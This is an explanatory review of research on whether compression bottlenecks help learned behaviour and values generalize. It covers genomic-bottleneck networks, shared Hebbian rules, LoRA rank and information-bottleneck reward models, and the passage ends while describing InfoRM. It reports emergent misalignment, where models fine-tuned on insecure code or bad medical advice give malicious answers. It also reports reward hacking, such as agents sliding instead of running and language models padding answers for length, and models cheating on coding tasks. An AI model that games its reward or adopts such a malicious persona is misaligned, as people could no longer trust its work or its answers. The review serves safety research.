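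The team compressed the 636,010 parameters of the p-network for digits into 1,973, a 322-fold reduction. At 32 bits each, the compressed parameters take about 63,000 bits. The correct answers for the 60,000 training images take about 200,000 bits, at 3.3 bits per digit. The compressed parameters were therefore too small to store all the answers, which is the first step in the argument that bottlenecks make learning more general.

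The labels are part of the decoder and add their own assumptions. Each pixel's label gives its position in a code where neighbouring positions differ by only one digit. This makes it easy for the g-network to give neighbouring pixels similar weights, which suits images. With random labels, a much larger g-network would probably have been needed to produce the same pattern of weights.

The method models only the genome's limited storage, not the other limits that people call a genomic bottleneck. In step 2, for example, what the p-network has learned goes back into the code. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but it helps isolate the effect of a small code.

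### Digits, clothes and house numbers

With a 322-fold code, the p-network recognised 94% of new digits, compared with 98% for a fully trained network without compression. With a 1,038-fold code, it recognised 79%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as cars and cats, accuracy was 76% with a 92-fold code and 56% with a 361-fold code, compared with 89% after full training. These scores are impressive for networks that had no training after the g-network generated them, but compression still lowered accuracy on new images of the same kind, and tighter compression lowered it further.

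The case for a bottleneck therefore depends on transfer. The team started training on one task with weights learned on another, with and without compression. Some tests in the table appear only in the supplement to Shuvaev and colleagues' 2022 preprint.

| Original task → new task | Layers transferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits → clothing | All | Slower than a fresh start, with or without compression |
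| Clothing → digits | All | Slower than a fresh start, with or without compression |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | All | Much faster than a fresh start, equally so with or without compression |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | First, or first two | Faster with compression than without |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | Last two | Slower than a fresh start with compression |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | Various | Faster than a fresh start, with no significant difference from compression |

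Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that classifying digits and clothing is too simple to require general knowledge of images. Since uncompressed weights didn't transfer either, there may have been nothing useful for the g-network to keep. Even so, a bottleneck that removed only the incidental details of the digit images should at least have made transfer less harmful.

The compressed digit network's first-layer weights looked more general than the uncompressed network's. They resembled Gabor filters, which detect edges at particular angles, while the uncompressed network's weights looked more like templates for individual digits. Yet compression didn't improve transfer to clothing images, so features that look general aren't enough to show that a learner will generalize.

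Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers was more successful. Starting from uncompressed CIFAR-10 weights cut training from about 20 epochs (passes through the training data) to one. Compressed weights worked just as well, although the code had 92 times fewer parameters. (The team's graph labels suggest this was the 146-fold code instead.) So the bottleneck preserved nearly everything that helped with house numbers, but this result isn't evidence that it made the knowledge broader, since the uncompressed weights transferred equally well.

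Compression brought a clear advantage only in the early layers. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred the first layer alone and gave the others random weights, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 epochs with compression and 4.8 without. The last two layers seem to have held features specific to the original categories. The researchers compare this with animal vision, where the early stages are similar across species and the later ones are more specialised.

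This pattern is not very encouraging for values. Early layers process what is in the image, and the last layers turn that information into an answer. Values affect what a system chooses, so they presumably depend heavily on the later stages, where transfer was worst. A customer-service model moved to a hospital could keep its understanding of language but lose its honesty.

Part of the gain in speed may also have come from the overall distribution of the generated weights rather than from better features. In one control experiment, the team shuffled the weights that the g-network had generated for digits, which removed their pattern and kept only their distribution. Accuracy fell to chance, but the network then learned markedly faster than one with ordinary random weights, so a well-chosen spread of large and small weights must help by itself. Running the same control on the first layer for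 house numbers would show how much of the 1.5-fold gain came from the pattern.

### The runner that stopped tumbling

Shuvaev and colleagues also compressed agents that learn from rewards. On the video game BeamRider, a code 492 times smaller than the original network produced an agent that played almost as well in its first game as after full training, and codes up to about 3,500 times smaller than the network still worked well. These agents played the same game before and after compression, so their scores are little evidence of how well they would generalize to other tasks.

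Their other task, HalfCheetah, comes closest to a test of motivation. The agent controls a simulated cheetah by applying forces at six joints, and it earns reward for moving forward quickly and loses some for using force. The designers presumably wanted the cheetah to run, but the reward doesn't require it. After several thousand episodes, uncompressed agents sometimes ran. More often they tumbled along on their heads or flipped over and slid on their backs, which often earned about as much reward as running. Shuvaev and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend.

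The team then compressed the agent's 6,092 parameters 4.9-fold, to about 1,240. The compressed agents scored close to the final level from their first episode and ran conventionally, without tumbling or flipping.

Next, the team increased gravity by half. The compressed agents did badly at first but improved fairly quickly over several hundred episodes, while agents that started from uncompressed weights learned much more slowly. Shuvaev and colleagues explain that sliding and tumbling don't work well under stronger gravity, so the uncompressed agents had to unlearn them first. If that is right, the bottleneck removed a trick that happened to work in training and kept a method that was easier to adapt, which is what people who expect a narrow channel to produce broader values would predict.

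The evidence is limited, though. The learning curves come from four training runs, and the paper describes the agents' movements without counting how many tumbled. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If three in four uncompressed agents tumbled (an invented figure), four agents in a row would all run normally about once in 256 tries. More seriously, the compressed agents were also trained differently, with the g-network repeatedly replacing their weights. That might discourage odd movements even if the g-network were as large as the p-network. Compression was also much milder than in the 322-fold code for digits.

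Even if compression did cause the normal running, it might not have directly made the agents adapt faster. Some uncompressed agents also learned to run normally. If they adapted to stronger gravity as quickly as the compressed ones, then the way of running would explain the advantage, and compression would matter only because it made that way of running more likely. There is no general reason for compression to favor normal running. If sliding had been easier for the g-network to encode, the same compression limit would presumably have produced more sliding.

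The gravity test also measured how fast the agents relearned rather than how well they kept what they had learned, because both kinds of agent went on receiving reward under the new gravity. The hospital in the earlier example uses its model without further training, so the compressed agents' poor start is more relevant to that case.

The team compressed the agent's policy and left the reward unchanged. The reward was already very short, just speed minus effort, and it allowed the agent to slide on its back because it had no term for staying upright. Compressing the policy, which determines how the agent pursues the reward, seems to have reduced this problem. A bottleneck on the reward itself could easily have made it worse.

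Faster adaptation doesn't require a small code either. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution in a population of networks. Each network trained briefly on a task, and the best learners produced the next generation. Their offspring inherited all the weights that the parents had *before* training, uncompressed but with some random changes, so selection favoured networks that learned quickly. On a task of matching plants and animals with their attributes, 4,000 generations reduced the training a network needed from 1,597 epochs to 148. This wasn't transfer to a new task, because the networks were learning the same task they had evolved to learn.

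On CIFAR-10, in contrast, Shuvaev and colleagues found that compression gave networks a better starting point but didn't make them learn any faster. The runner's quick adaptation therefore isn't a general effect of their method.

### Fewer rules for learning

A genome also has to specify how a brain learns, and a bottleneck can apply to that instead of to the weights. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, studied agents that start each episode with random weights and adjust them as they move. In Hebbian learning, a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins:

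change in weight = η × (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

Here x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and an evolutionary search chooses the five numbers η, A, B, C and D that define the learning rule. In earlier work, every connection had its own rule, and Palm and colleagues suspected that such rules stored specific behaviour instead of a general way to learn. They predicted that agents would generalize better if many connections had to share a few rules.

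The experiments used a simulated four-legged walker and a racing car. The plan was to train each agent on four versions of its task, such as walking with a damaged leg or driving with less friction, and test it on a fifth. With one rule for every 128 connections, the walker covered an average distance of 0 on its normal body, compared with 928 when each connection had its own rule. The car scored 6, compared with 674. Changing the number of rules didn't help the walker.

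Palm and colleagues blame the search, which had to find good rules and also decide which connections should use each one. It is hard to do either before the other is settled. A different optimiser raised the walker's distance to 555, still far below the distance reached by agents without shared rules. Since the original agents failed even on the tasks they trained on, the experiment hardly tested whether sharing rules improves generalization. It does show that training may fail to find a good compressed solution even if one exists. Shuvaev and colleagues had a related problem with their deeper image network, which couldn't learn from the weights of an untrained g-network. They solved it by phasing in the generated weights over many rounds.

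Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, also narrowed the bottleneck gradually. They began with a separate rule for each of 12,288 connections, then repeatedly merged similar rules and continued training until 384 were left. They evolved the agents on a standard four-legged body and tested them on 30 altered bodies the agents had never controlled. Agents with merged rules generalized better than those that kept all their rules. This is better evidence for a helpful bottleneck than the runner result, because the agents had to control new bodies using only the learning rules they already had.

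How the agents reached a small number of rules also mattered. Agents that started with only 500 rules did worse than those that merged their rules down to 384. A small network with fixed weights also generalized badly, so having few parameters wasn't enough. Adding noise to the inputs during training improved generalization about as much as merging did. Merging may therefore have helped in the same way as other methods that stop a learner from relying on exact details, with no special benefit from a short code.

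Counting only the rules also overstates how much shorter the code was. The 384 rules contain 1,920 numbers, 32 times fewer than before, but the agent also needs to know which rule each of the 12,288 connections uses. Choosing one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so a plain list of the choices takes about 105,000 bits. The rules themselves take about 61,000 bits, at 32 bits per number. With the list included, the code is only about 12 times shorter than the original.

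None of these agents could change what it pursued. Palm and colleagues point out that their agents don't observe any reward while acting, so every version of the task has to share the same goal. The experiments test whether an agent keeps a skill in a new body, whereas a test of values would have to check whether it still pursued the right thing in that body.

### Links that withstand noise

Robustness includes withstanding damage to the network itself. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi and colleagues tested this with networks that had to remember a stream of binary digits. One task was to report whether the last n digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each network began with one module of 20 to 80 neurons. Whenever it got more than 98% of its current problems right, it gained a copy of that module and a harder version of the task. The copies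 were identical inside, but the links between them had to be learned. Training set these links directly in half of the networks, and a small g-network generated them in the rest.

Both kinds of network learned to handle sequences of 40 digits, but the g-network needed far fewer trainable parameters. The researchers then added random noise to the links. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, networks with generated links kept significantly more of their accuracy on both this task and a second memory task. Larger modules made both kinds of network more robust, probably because they contain more redundancy. The researchers trained eight networks for each combination of method and module size, compared with four runs for the HalfCheetah learning curves.

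Generated links between one pair of modules closely resembled those between the next pair, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained links. This regularity might explain the robustness, but so might a difference in scale. Hamidi and colleagues added the same absolute amount of noise to both kinds of link, although the weights of the two kinds differed in size and spread. If the generated weights were larger, the noise would have been smaller in proportion and would have done less damage for that reason alone.

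Hamidi and colleagues also added noise to the finished links, not to the g-network. Damage to a compressed code like the g-network could be worse, because each of its parameters affects many links. A developer who trains a small adapter would have the equivalent concern if further training changed the adapter itself. The result with noisy links doesn't cover that case, and training the g-networks was already more sensitive to the random starting weights than direct training was.

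### When a smaller code helps

Compression helped most clearly when the uncompressed learner had used its extra freedom to learn something that worked mainly in training. The sliding cheetah relied on normal gravity, and thousands of separate learning rules could adapt to the details of one body. Compression brought no gain when the old task was of little use for the new one, as with digits and clothing, or when the uncompressed weights already transferred well. It failed completely when the search couldn't find a good compressed solution.

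The decoder also made a large difference. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) generated networks from gene-based wiring rules. Each neuron expresses genes at different levels, and interactions between those genes set the strength of each connection. In the first version, training set each neuron's gene levels separately. This version had about 10% as many parameters as an ordinary one-layer digit classifier and reached only 25% accuracy.

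They then placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene most active around one point, with its activity fading with distance, as can happen in a developing embryo. Three numbers described a gene's activity across the whole layer. With the same 10% of the parameters, accuracy rose to about 93%, matching the ordinary classifier. The limit was equally tight in both versions, but the second was built so that nearby neurons would tend to be similar.

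A larger version of the spatial model reached over 80% accuracy with 4,000-fold compression, about four times the compression at which Shuvaev and colleagues' g-network reached 79%. But it did no better than a code built on random patterns, so the biological details may not have contributed much at that size.

Barabási and colleagues also compared a standard image network with one generated by their wiring rules. Both had 61,706 trainable parameters. On CIFAR-10, the generated network scored 52.5% and the standard one 50.6%. The gain is small, and a tighter limit on parameters can't explain it, because both networks had the same number.

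## Language models fine-tuned with few parameters

Most of the networks in those experiments sorted images or practised a skill with a fixed goal. A pretrained language model already has concepts such as honesty and malice, and a little further training can change which of them shapes its answers. Researchers can vary the bottleneck by changing the size of the adapter, while keeping the model and the training data the same. If a narrow bottleneck makes values generalize more broadly, a model that learns one kind of behaviour through a small adapter should pick up a general disposition, while a model with a large adapter should be more likely to learn only the habit in its training examples.

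### What a low rank restricts

A LoRA adapter changes each frozen weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + s × BA

Here s is a fixed scale, A has r rows, and B has r columns, where r is the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 1, the adapter can compute only one number from the input and shift the output by that amount along one fixed direction.

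Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has many 5,120-by-5,120 matrices, each with about 26 million weights. For each of these matrices, a rank-1 adapter trains 10,240 numbers and a rank-64 adapter trains 655,360.

Even a rank-1 adapter can store many exceptions, as in the much smaller model described earlier. Applied to all of this model's linear layers, it trains about eight million parameters, and a condition such as "only when writing code" should use very little of that capacity. If a low-rank adapter fails to learn the condition, it is probably because low rank restricts the form of the change, not because the adapter has too few parameters.

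### Bad code and bad character

Emergent misalignment is a good test case because a narrow lesson can have very broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that roughly 20% of answers were misaligned for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open coding model. Some answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

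In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigate why a model trained in only one bad habit would become generally bad. They note that experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict this. They trained a model on bad medical advice instead of code. After 6,000 examples, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

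The team tried to limit the model's bad advice to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects, but broad misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad. The broad misalignment disappeared when they diluted the bad advice about twelvefold, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A penalty worked better. The team trained the model to minimise

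loss on bad medical advice + λ × change in its answers on other subjects

The researchers measured the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models also seemed misaligned only on medical questions, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters. Those models had learned the general disposition too weakly for it to show before the scaling.

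Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- The general solution had a lower loss on the medical examples themselves, and reached it with a smaller change to the parameters.
- Random noise in the trained parameters raised the loss of the narrow solution faster.
- When the team lifted the penalty and went on training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

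The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because any extra penalty tends to raise the loss on the main task. The third is more convincing because training started from a working narrow solution and still moved to the general one, even though nothing pushed it towards misbehaviour elsewhere.

The team ran these comparisons on a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a single steering vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers added to the model's activations at one layer. All three could represent the narrow solution, even the steering vector, which was the tightest limit, and the general solution did better in all three. A steering vector is the same for every input, so the restriction to medicine must have come from how the model's later layers responded to it.

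One smaller result does suggest that adapter size matters. The team also got narrow models by training repeatedly on a handful of examples. A rank-1 adapter stayed narrow with about 4 different examples, and a rank-32 adapter with 15 to 25. The larger adapter could apparently memorise more cases before it adopted a general rule, as the first step of the argument for bottlenecks predicts. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

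### The cost of an extra condition

A proposed explanation is that the narrow habit depends on a condition. "Give bad advice" is one instruction, while "if the question is medical, give bad advice" also requires the model to decide whether the question is medical. Any doubt about that lowers the probability the model assigns to the bad advice in the training data.

The usual training loss punishes such doubts severely, since it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer. Suppose the ungated model always gives the bad answer a probability of 90%. Its average loss is 0.15 bits. The gated model gives it 95% when the gate works and 1% when the gate fails, which happens once in 20 questions. Its average loss is 0.40 bits, even though it does better than the ungated model on 19 questions out of 20. (These figures are invented.)

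Some questions are hard to classify, which is a reply to the obvious objection that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Jaw pain, for example, might call for a doctor or a dentist, and a model that is only 95% sure the question is medical has to hedge a little. The explanation predicts that a narrow model will be less confident in its bad advice when a question looks less medical, which would be fairly easy to check.

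Minimum description length also favors dropping the gate. Here the rare exception is "behave well outside medicine", which never came up because the training data contained only medical questions. The penalty worked because it added cases where the exception mattered. This reasoning applies to an adapter of any size, so it explains why general misalignment is the default but does not show that a smaller adapter makes it more likely.

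### The character a model falls back on

The gate explains why a model might learn "be bad" rather than "be bad about medicine", but not why bad code, bad medical advice and praise for Hitler are related. One answer is the persona selection model, according to which a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, because its training text comes from many kinds of people. Later training mostly selects one character and refines it. Someone who knowingly gives dangerous advice is likely to be unpleasant in other ways too, so training on such advice makes the model more likely to adopt that whole character.

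Researchers look for such characters as persona directions, which they compute as the difference between a model's average activations during misaligned answers and during aligned ones. Drake and Eberstadt found that such a direction could separate the two kinds of answer quite well in Qwen2.5-32B's base model, before any instruction training. Adding the direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the model it came from raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a medically misaligned model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

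These directions seem to influence behaviour, but not in a simple way. When the researchers pushed a model away from the direction *during* full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28% on average over three runs. They suggest that training compensated for the push by moving the model further towards the persona.

If the account is right, a small adapter could make a learned value generalize more broadly by relying on a character the model already has, as defenders of bottlenecks hope. A larger update could instead develop separate mechanisms for the narrow task and leave that character unchanged.

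### Ten per cent at rank 1

Drake and Eberstadt tested this idea most directly, by comparing adapters of different ranks. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code with adapters of four ranks, and also by full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They asked each model the eight general questions 100 times, then used another model to judge the answers and count those that were both coherent and misaligned.

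| What they trained | Numbers trained per 5,120 × 5,120 matrix | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10,240 | 10.4% |
| Rank 8 | 81,920 | 7.4% |
| Rank 32 | 327,680 | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 655,360 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 26,214,400 | 0.3% |

(The last figure pools four training runs, while the others come from one run each.)

Models with smaller adapters misbehaved more broadly, as the first view predicts. Misbehaviour declined with adapter size partly because models with larger adapters more often answered ordinary questions with computer code, which the judge didn't count as misaligned. But among coherent prose answers, the misaligned share still fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64.

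Drake and Eberstadt also looked for signs that the small adapters were taking a shortcut. Before fine-tuning, they pushed the model's activations towards the misaligned persona and measured whether this made the insecure code easier to predict. It did, with a slope of −0.52, while pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning the slope was close to zero, as if the model no longer depended on the persona. But before fine-tuning the slope for *secure* code was already −0.37, so most of the initial effect had nothing to do with the security holes.

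Chance could account for some of the pattern. When the researchers repeated the rank-32 training with different random seeds, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 0.1% to 5.5%. That range is wider than the gap between any two neighbouring ranks in the table, so the exact order of the results is unreliable without repeated runs.

The evidence for a difference between adapters and full fine-tuning is much stronger. The rank-32 adapter produced broad misalignment in four of five runs, while full fine-tuning never exceeded 0.75% misaligned answers in five runs. The adapter also produced more misalignment in a single comparison on a coding version of the same model, with 16 misaligned answers out of 400, compared with 1 out of 160 for full fine-tuning.

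### Rank or amount of training?

A rank-1 adapter also learns more slowly than a rank-64 adapter at the same learning rate, which is the size of each training step. The small adapters might therefore have behaved worse because they were at an earlier stage of learning. To check, Drake and Eberstadt trained ranks 1 and 64 at three learning rates. Here are the six runs in order of their final training loss:

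| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% |

The first adapter learned nothing and wrote no code. Among the others, misalignment mostly fell as the loss fell, and the most gently trained rank-64 adapter was more misaligned than the hardest-trained rank-1 adapter. Among coherent prose answers, however, the rank-1 adapter was more misaligned, at 19.6% against 8.1%. Every rank-64 run reached a lower loss than every rank-1 run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from that of further training. The researchers had predicted that rank 1 would be worse at every learning rate, and they report that the prediction failed. They now describe the result as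 a joint effect of rank and training.

If the amount of training explains the result, a broad disposition may be just a stage a model passes through before it learns the details. A developer hoping to use a small adapter as a bottleneck could then get the same breadth from a large adapter by stopping training early, and would lose it from the small one by training longer.

But further training doesn't always narrow the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models with adapters on different narrow datasets, and in most cases broad misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with a variety of learning-rate schedules, hoping one would lead to a narrow solution. None produced a model that was clearly better behaved at a similar or lower loss. The narrow habit replaced the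 general disposition only in Drake and Eberstadt's runs on insecure code.

Amount of training doesn't explain the results of full fine-tuning either. Full fine-tuning ended at a higher loss than adapters trained with the same software (about 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.17) and still produced almost no broad misalignment. At a lower learning rate, its loss was about the same as the adapters', and only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned. Changing all the weights kept what the model learned narrow for some reason other than how well it had learned the task.

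The size of the change doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on how far the weights moved from their starting values. As they tightened the penalty, the share of the model's code that was insecure fell from 9.9% to zero, but broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or below, so the model simply learned less. Limiting the size of the change can therefore have quite different effects from limiting its rank, even if people call both of them bottlenecks.

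### Smaller models and medical advice

The pattern across ranks also disappears when the model or the training data changes. On Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the same range of adapters produced about 2% misaligned answers or fewer, with no peak at rank 1. These smaller models were trained on the same data under the same kind of limit, so the difference must come from the pretrained model, which acts as the decoder. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pushing activations towards the misaligned persona didn't make insecure code easier to predict. The model does have such a persona, since training on bad medical advice brought it out, but the persona doesn't seem to help with writing insecure code.

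Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers, compared with 25 to 28% for a rank-32 adapter. Training on good medical advice produced 1% or less with either method. Training all the weights instead of a rank-32 adapter removed nearly all of the broad misalignment from insecure code, but only a small part of it from bad medical advice.

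Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to how close each lesson is to the general disposition. In their view, insecure code is far from general malice, so a model with enough capacity can learn it separately, whereas learning to give harmful medical advice already takes the model most of the way to being harmful in general. More explicitly harmful lessons don't always generalize more, though. In independent ratings, extreme-sports advice was the most explicitly harmful of four datasets, but full fine-tuning on it led to only 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with 13.9% for risky financial advice and 21.7% for medical advice.

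The explanation is still tentative, because the direct measure of closeness barely separates medical advice from code. It made one correct prediction, that medical advice would cause broad misalignment through an adapter as well, but almost any account of emergent misalignment would have predicted the same.

Changing the meaning of the training examples had a larger effect than changing the adapter's rank. In a technique called inoculation, the researchers added a note to the examples saying that the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate security exercise. With the same rank-32 adapter, misaligned answers fell from about 5% to zero out of 800 in each of three runs. Writing flawed code on request for an exercise isn't malicious, so the examples no longer suggested a malicious character. The note also weakened the habit of writing insecure code, reducing the insecure share of the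 model's code from about 28% to 10%.

### Narrow lessons in good behaviour

If a few bad lessons can make a model generally bad, a few good ones might have the opposite effect. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it only to be helpful, after which it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then used low-rank adapters to teach it safer behaviour from 1,000 examples, half about ordinary helpfulness and half about safety.

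Another model wrote the safety examples by criticising and revising harmful answers according to one of four short constitutions. The first was consequentialist, judging acts by their results. The second was deontological, with strict duties, and the third was based on Aristotle's account of the virtues. The fourth required the model to serve humans and let them choose the ultimate goals. For the narrow versions, all 500 safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts. The team also removed any that touched on a subject reserved for testing, such as weapons or misinformation.

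Good behaviour spread beyond the training subjects with all four constitutions. Even the worst narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the helpful-only model on a general safety test, and the narrow models also improved on the subjects missing from their training. They were still less safe than models trained on all kinds of harm.

Safety tests like this one reward refusal, so a model that had learned only the crude but broad value of refusing anything suspicious would also score well. Del Pinal and colleagues have some evidence that the models learned more than this. They asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Models given consequentialist lessons about harassment or crime leaned towards consequentialist statements, and those given deontological lessons leaned towards statements about duty. The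 subordinate constitution's influence was less clear, and the helpful-only model already agreed with virtue ethics before any of this training. Endorsing a statement is also much weaker evidence of a value than acting on that value under pressure.

The constitution that worked best depended on how much the test differed from the training. The virtue-based model was the safest after training on all kinds of harm, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone. Choosing a constitution by its results on familiar cases could therefore favor one that generalizes less well to new cases.

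Jagadeesh and colleagues found a similar spread when they rewarded a much more capable model for honesty and related traits. In the narrowest version of this training, they used only conversations about health. The model still did better than its comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11 percentage points. For example, it cheated less on impossible coding tasks, and its reasoning was less deceptive.

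They also ran a control on their broader set of training conversations, rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the beneficial traits. The gains vanished, with no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. Both kinds of reward presumably carry about the same small amount of information per answer, so the difference came from what was rewarded, not from how narrow the channel was.

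The model trained on beneficial traits was somewhat cruder, in that it refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

Both teams' results show that narrow lessons in good behaviour can spread widely, but not whether they would spread more widely with a smaller adapter, because neither team varied the size of the update. The most informative experiment would repeat Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of ranks with Del Pinal and colleagues' lessons. A small adapter might favour a good character as insecure code favours a bad one, or kindness, like medical advice, might spread at any rank. Mistral-7B is also about the size of the smallest Qwen model, in which rank made no difference.

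### How far the disposition reaches, and how long it lasts

So far, "general disposition" has stood for whatever produces bad answers to eight questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that it is general. They tested misaligned models on 822 questions from real chatbot conversations. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of it lay from the average of the training examples. Answers became less evil as the distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (That figure is for the best layer and for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so single questions are probably harder to predict.)

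The format of the training examples also mattered. The researchers rewrote the same content as requests for either advice or code, and the code versions produced much less broad misalignment. Switching format changed the rate of misalignment by about half on average. Training on insecure code may therefore cause less broad misalignment than training on medical advice partly because the code looks less like the test questions, and not only because it is further from malice.

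These results are also evidence against the persona account. Models with a system prompt telling them to be evil should be playing an evil character, and on average their behaviour was almost unrelated to distance from the training data. The fine-tuned models' behaviour was related to that distance, so they hadn't simply switched character. However, the prompted models varied widely, with a correlation of −0.66 in one of the four and +0.69 in another.

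Their results on persona directions are harder to explain away. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were very similar, but the medical direction had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a medically misaligned model raised its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered them to 1.3%. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found only partial overlap between the directions from different datasets. So there may be several related misaligned personas, with the training data helping determine which one a model learns.

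A general disposition should also last. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how well broad misalignment persists by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Broad misalignment appeared at both rank 1 and rank 32. At first it seemed very easy to remove, since about 40 safe examples eliminated most of it and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

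Much of this occurred because the safe answers in the data happened to be much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The cure that had looked permanent depended on answer length, which has no bearing on ethics. The researchers conclude that the effect is real but more brittle than earlier work implied.

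This result is compatible with the finding that the general solution is more robust than the narrow one, because the two teams tested different kinds of robustness. Soligo and colleagues added noise to the trained weights and continued training on the same bad advice, whereas Rao and colleagues trained on good advice that contradicted it. Li and colleagues tested a third kind by adding random tokens to the end of a question, which barely changes its meaning. Depending on which tokens they added, the average evilness of a model's answers to the same question varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. So a disposition can evidently withstand noise in the weights and still depend heavily on the wording of a question.

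These objections don't undermine the comparison of ranks, because each adapter learned from the same examples in the same format. But they limit what we can conclude from it about breadth. A rate of 10% on eight questions could mean that the rank-1 model is slightly malicious everywhere, or that it is very malicious on questions that resemble its training and normal on the rest. If a low rank makes a disposition broader, misalignment should fall more slowly at rank 1 than at rank 64 as questions become less like the training data, but neither team measured that.

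## Reward models made to discard information

Researchers have also built bottlenecks into reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. These bottlenecks limit how much information from an answer can affect its score, whereas adapter rank limits how training can change a model. The results bear more directly on values than most of the evidence so far, because developers use reward models to teach language models what people want.

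### How a language model learns to pad its answers

To train a reward model, developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts the choice with

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises −log P for the choices people actually made.

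The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the language model can raise its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of writing better answers. This is reward hacking, as when the simulated cheetah earned its reward by sliding on its back.

Length is the best-known example. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model may give points for length itself. Suppose it gives one extra point for every 200 words. A hospital's language model that can't make its advice more accurate can still gain two points by adding 400 words of general caveats, which make its answers worse.

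Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the language model's answers move far from those it gave before reinforcement learning. This reduces hacking but also limits how much the answers can improve. A bottleneck in the reward model is meant to remove the errors that allow hacking.

### Keeping the preference and paying for the rest

Let X be the text of the answers, Y the label that records which one people preferred, and S the reward model's internal representation of the text. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. The information bottleneck objective is to maximise

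I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

The first term measures how much the representation reveals about the preference. The second measures how much it reveals about the text beyond what the label does, and β sets the penalty for each bit of this extra information. A label contains at most one bit, while two answers of a few hundred words contain thousands, so a reward model could in principle discard nearly everything it reads.

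*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this objective into a working reward model:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one answer, then outputs a mean and a spread for each dimension of the representation.
2. For each dimension, the program draws a random number ε and computes s = mean + spread × ε.
3. A small network turns these noisy numbers into a score.
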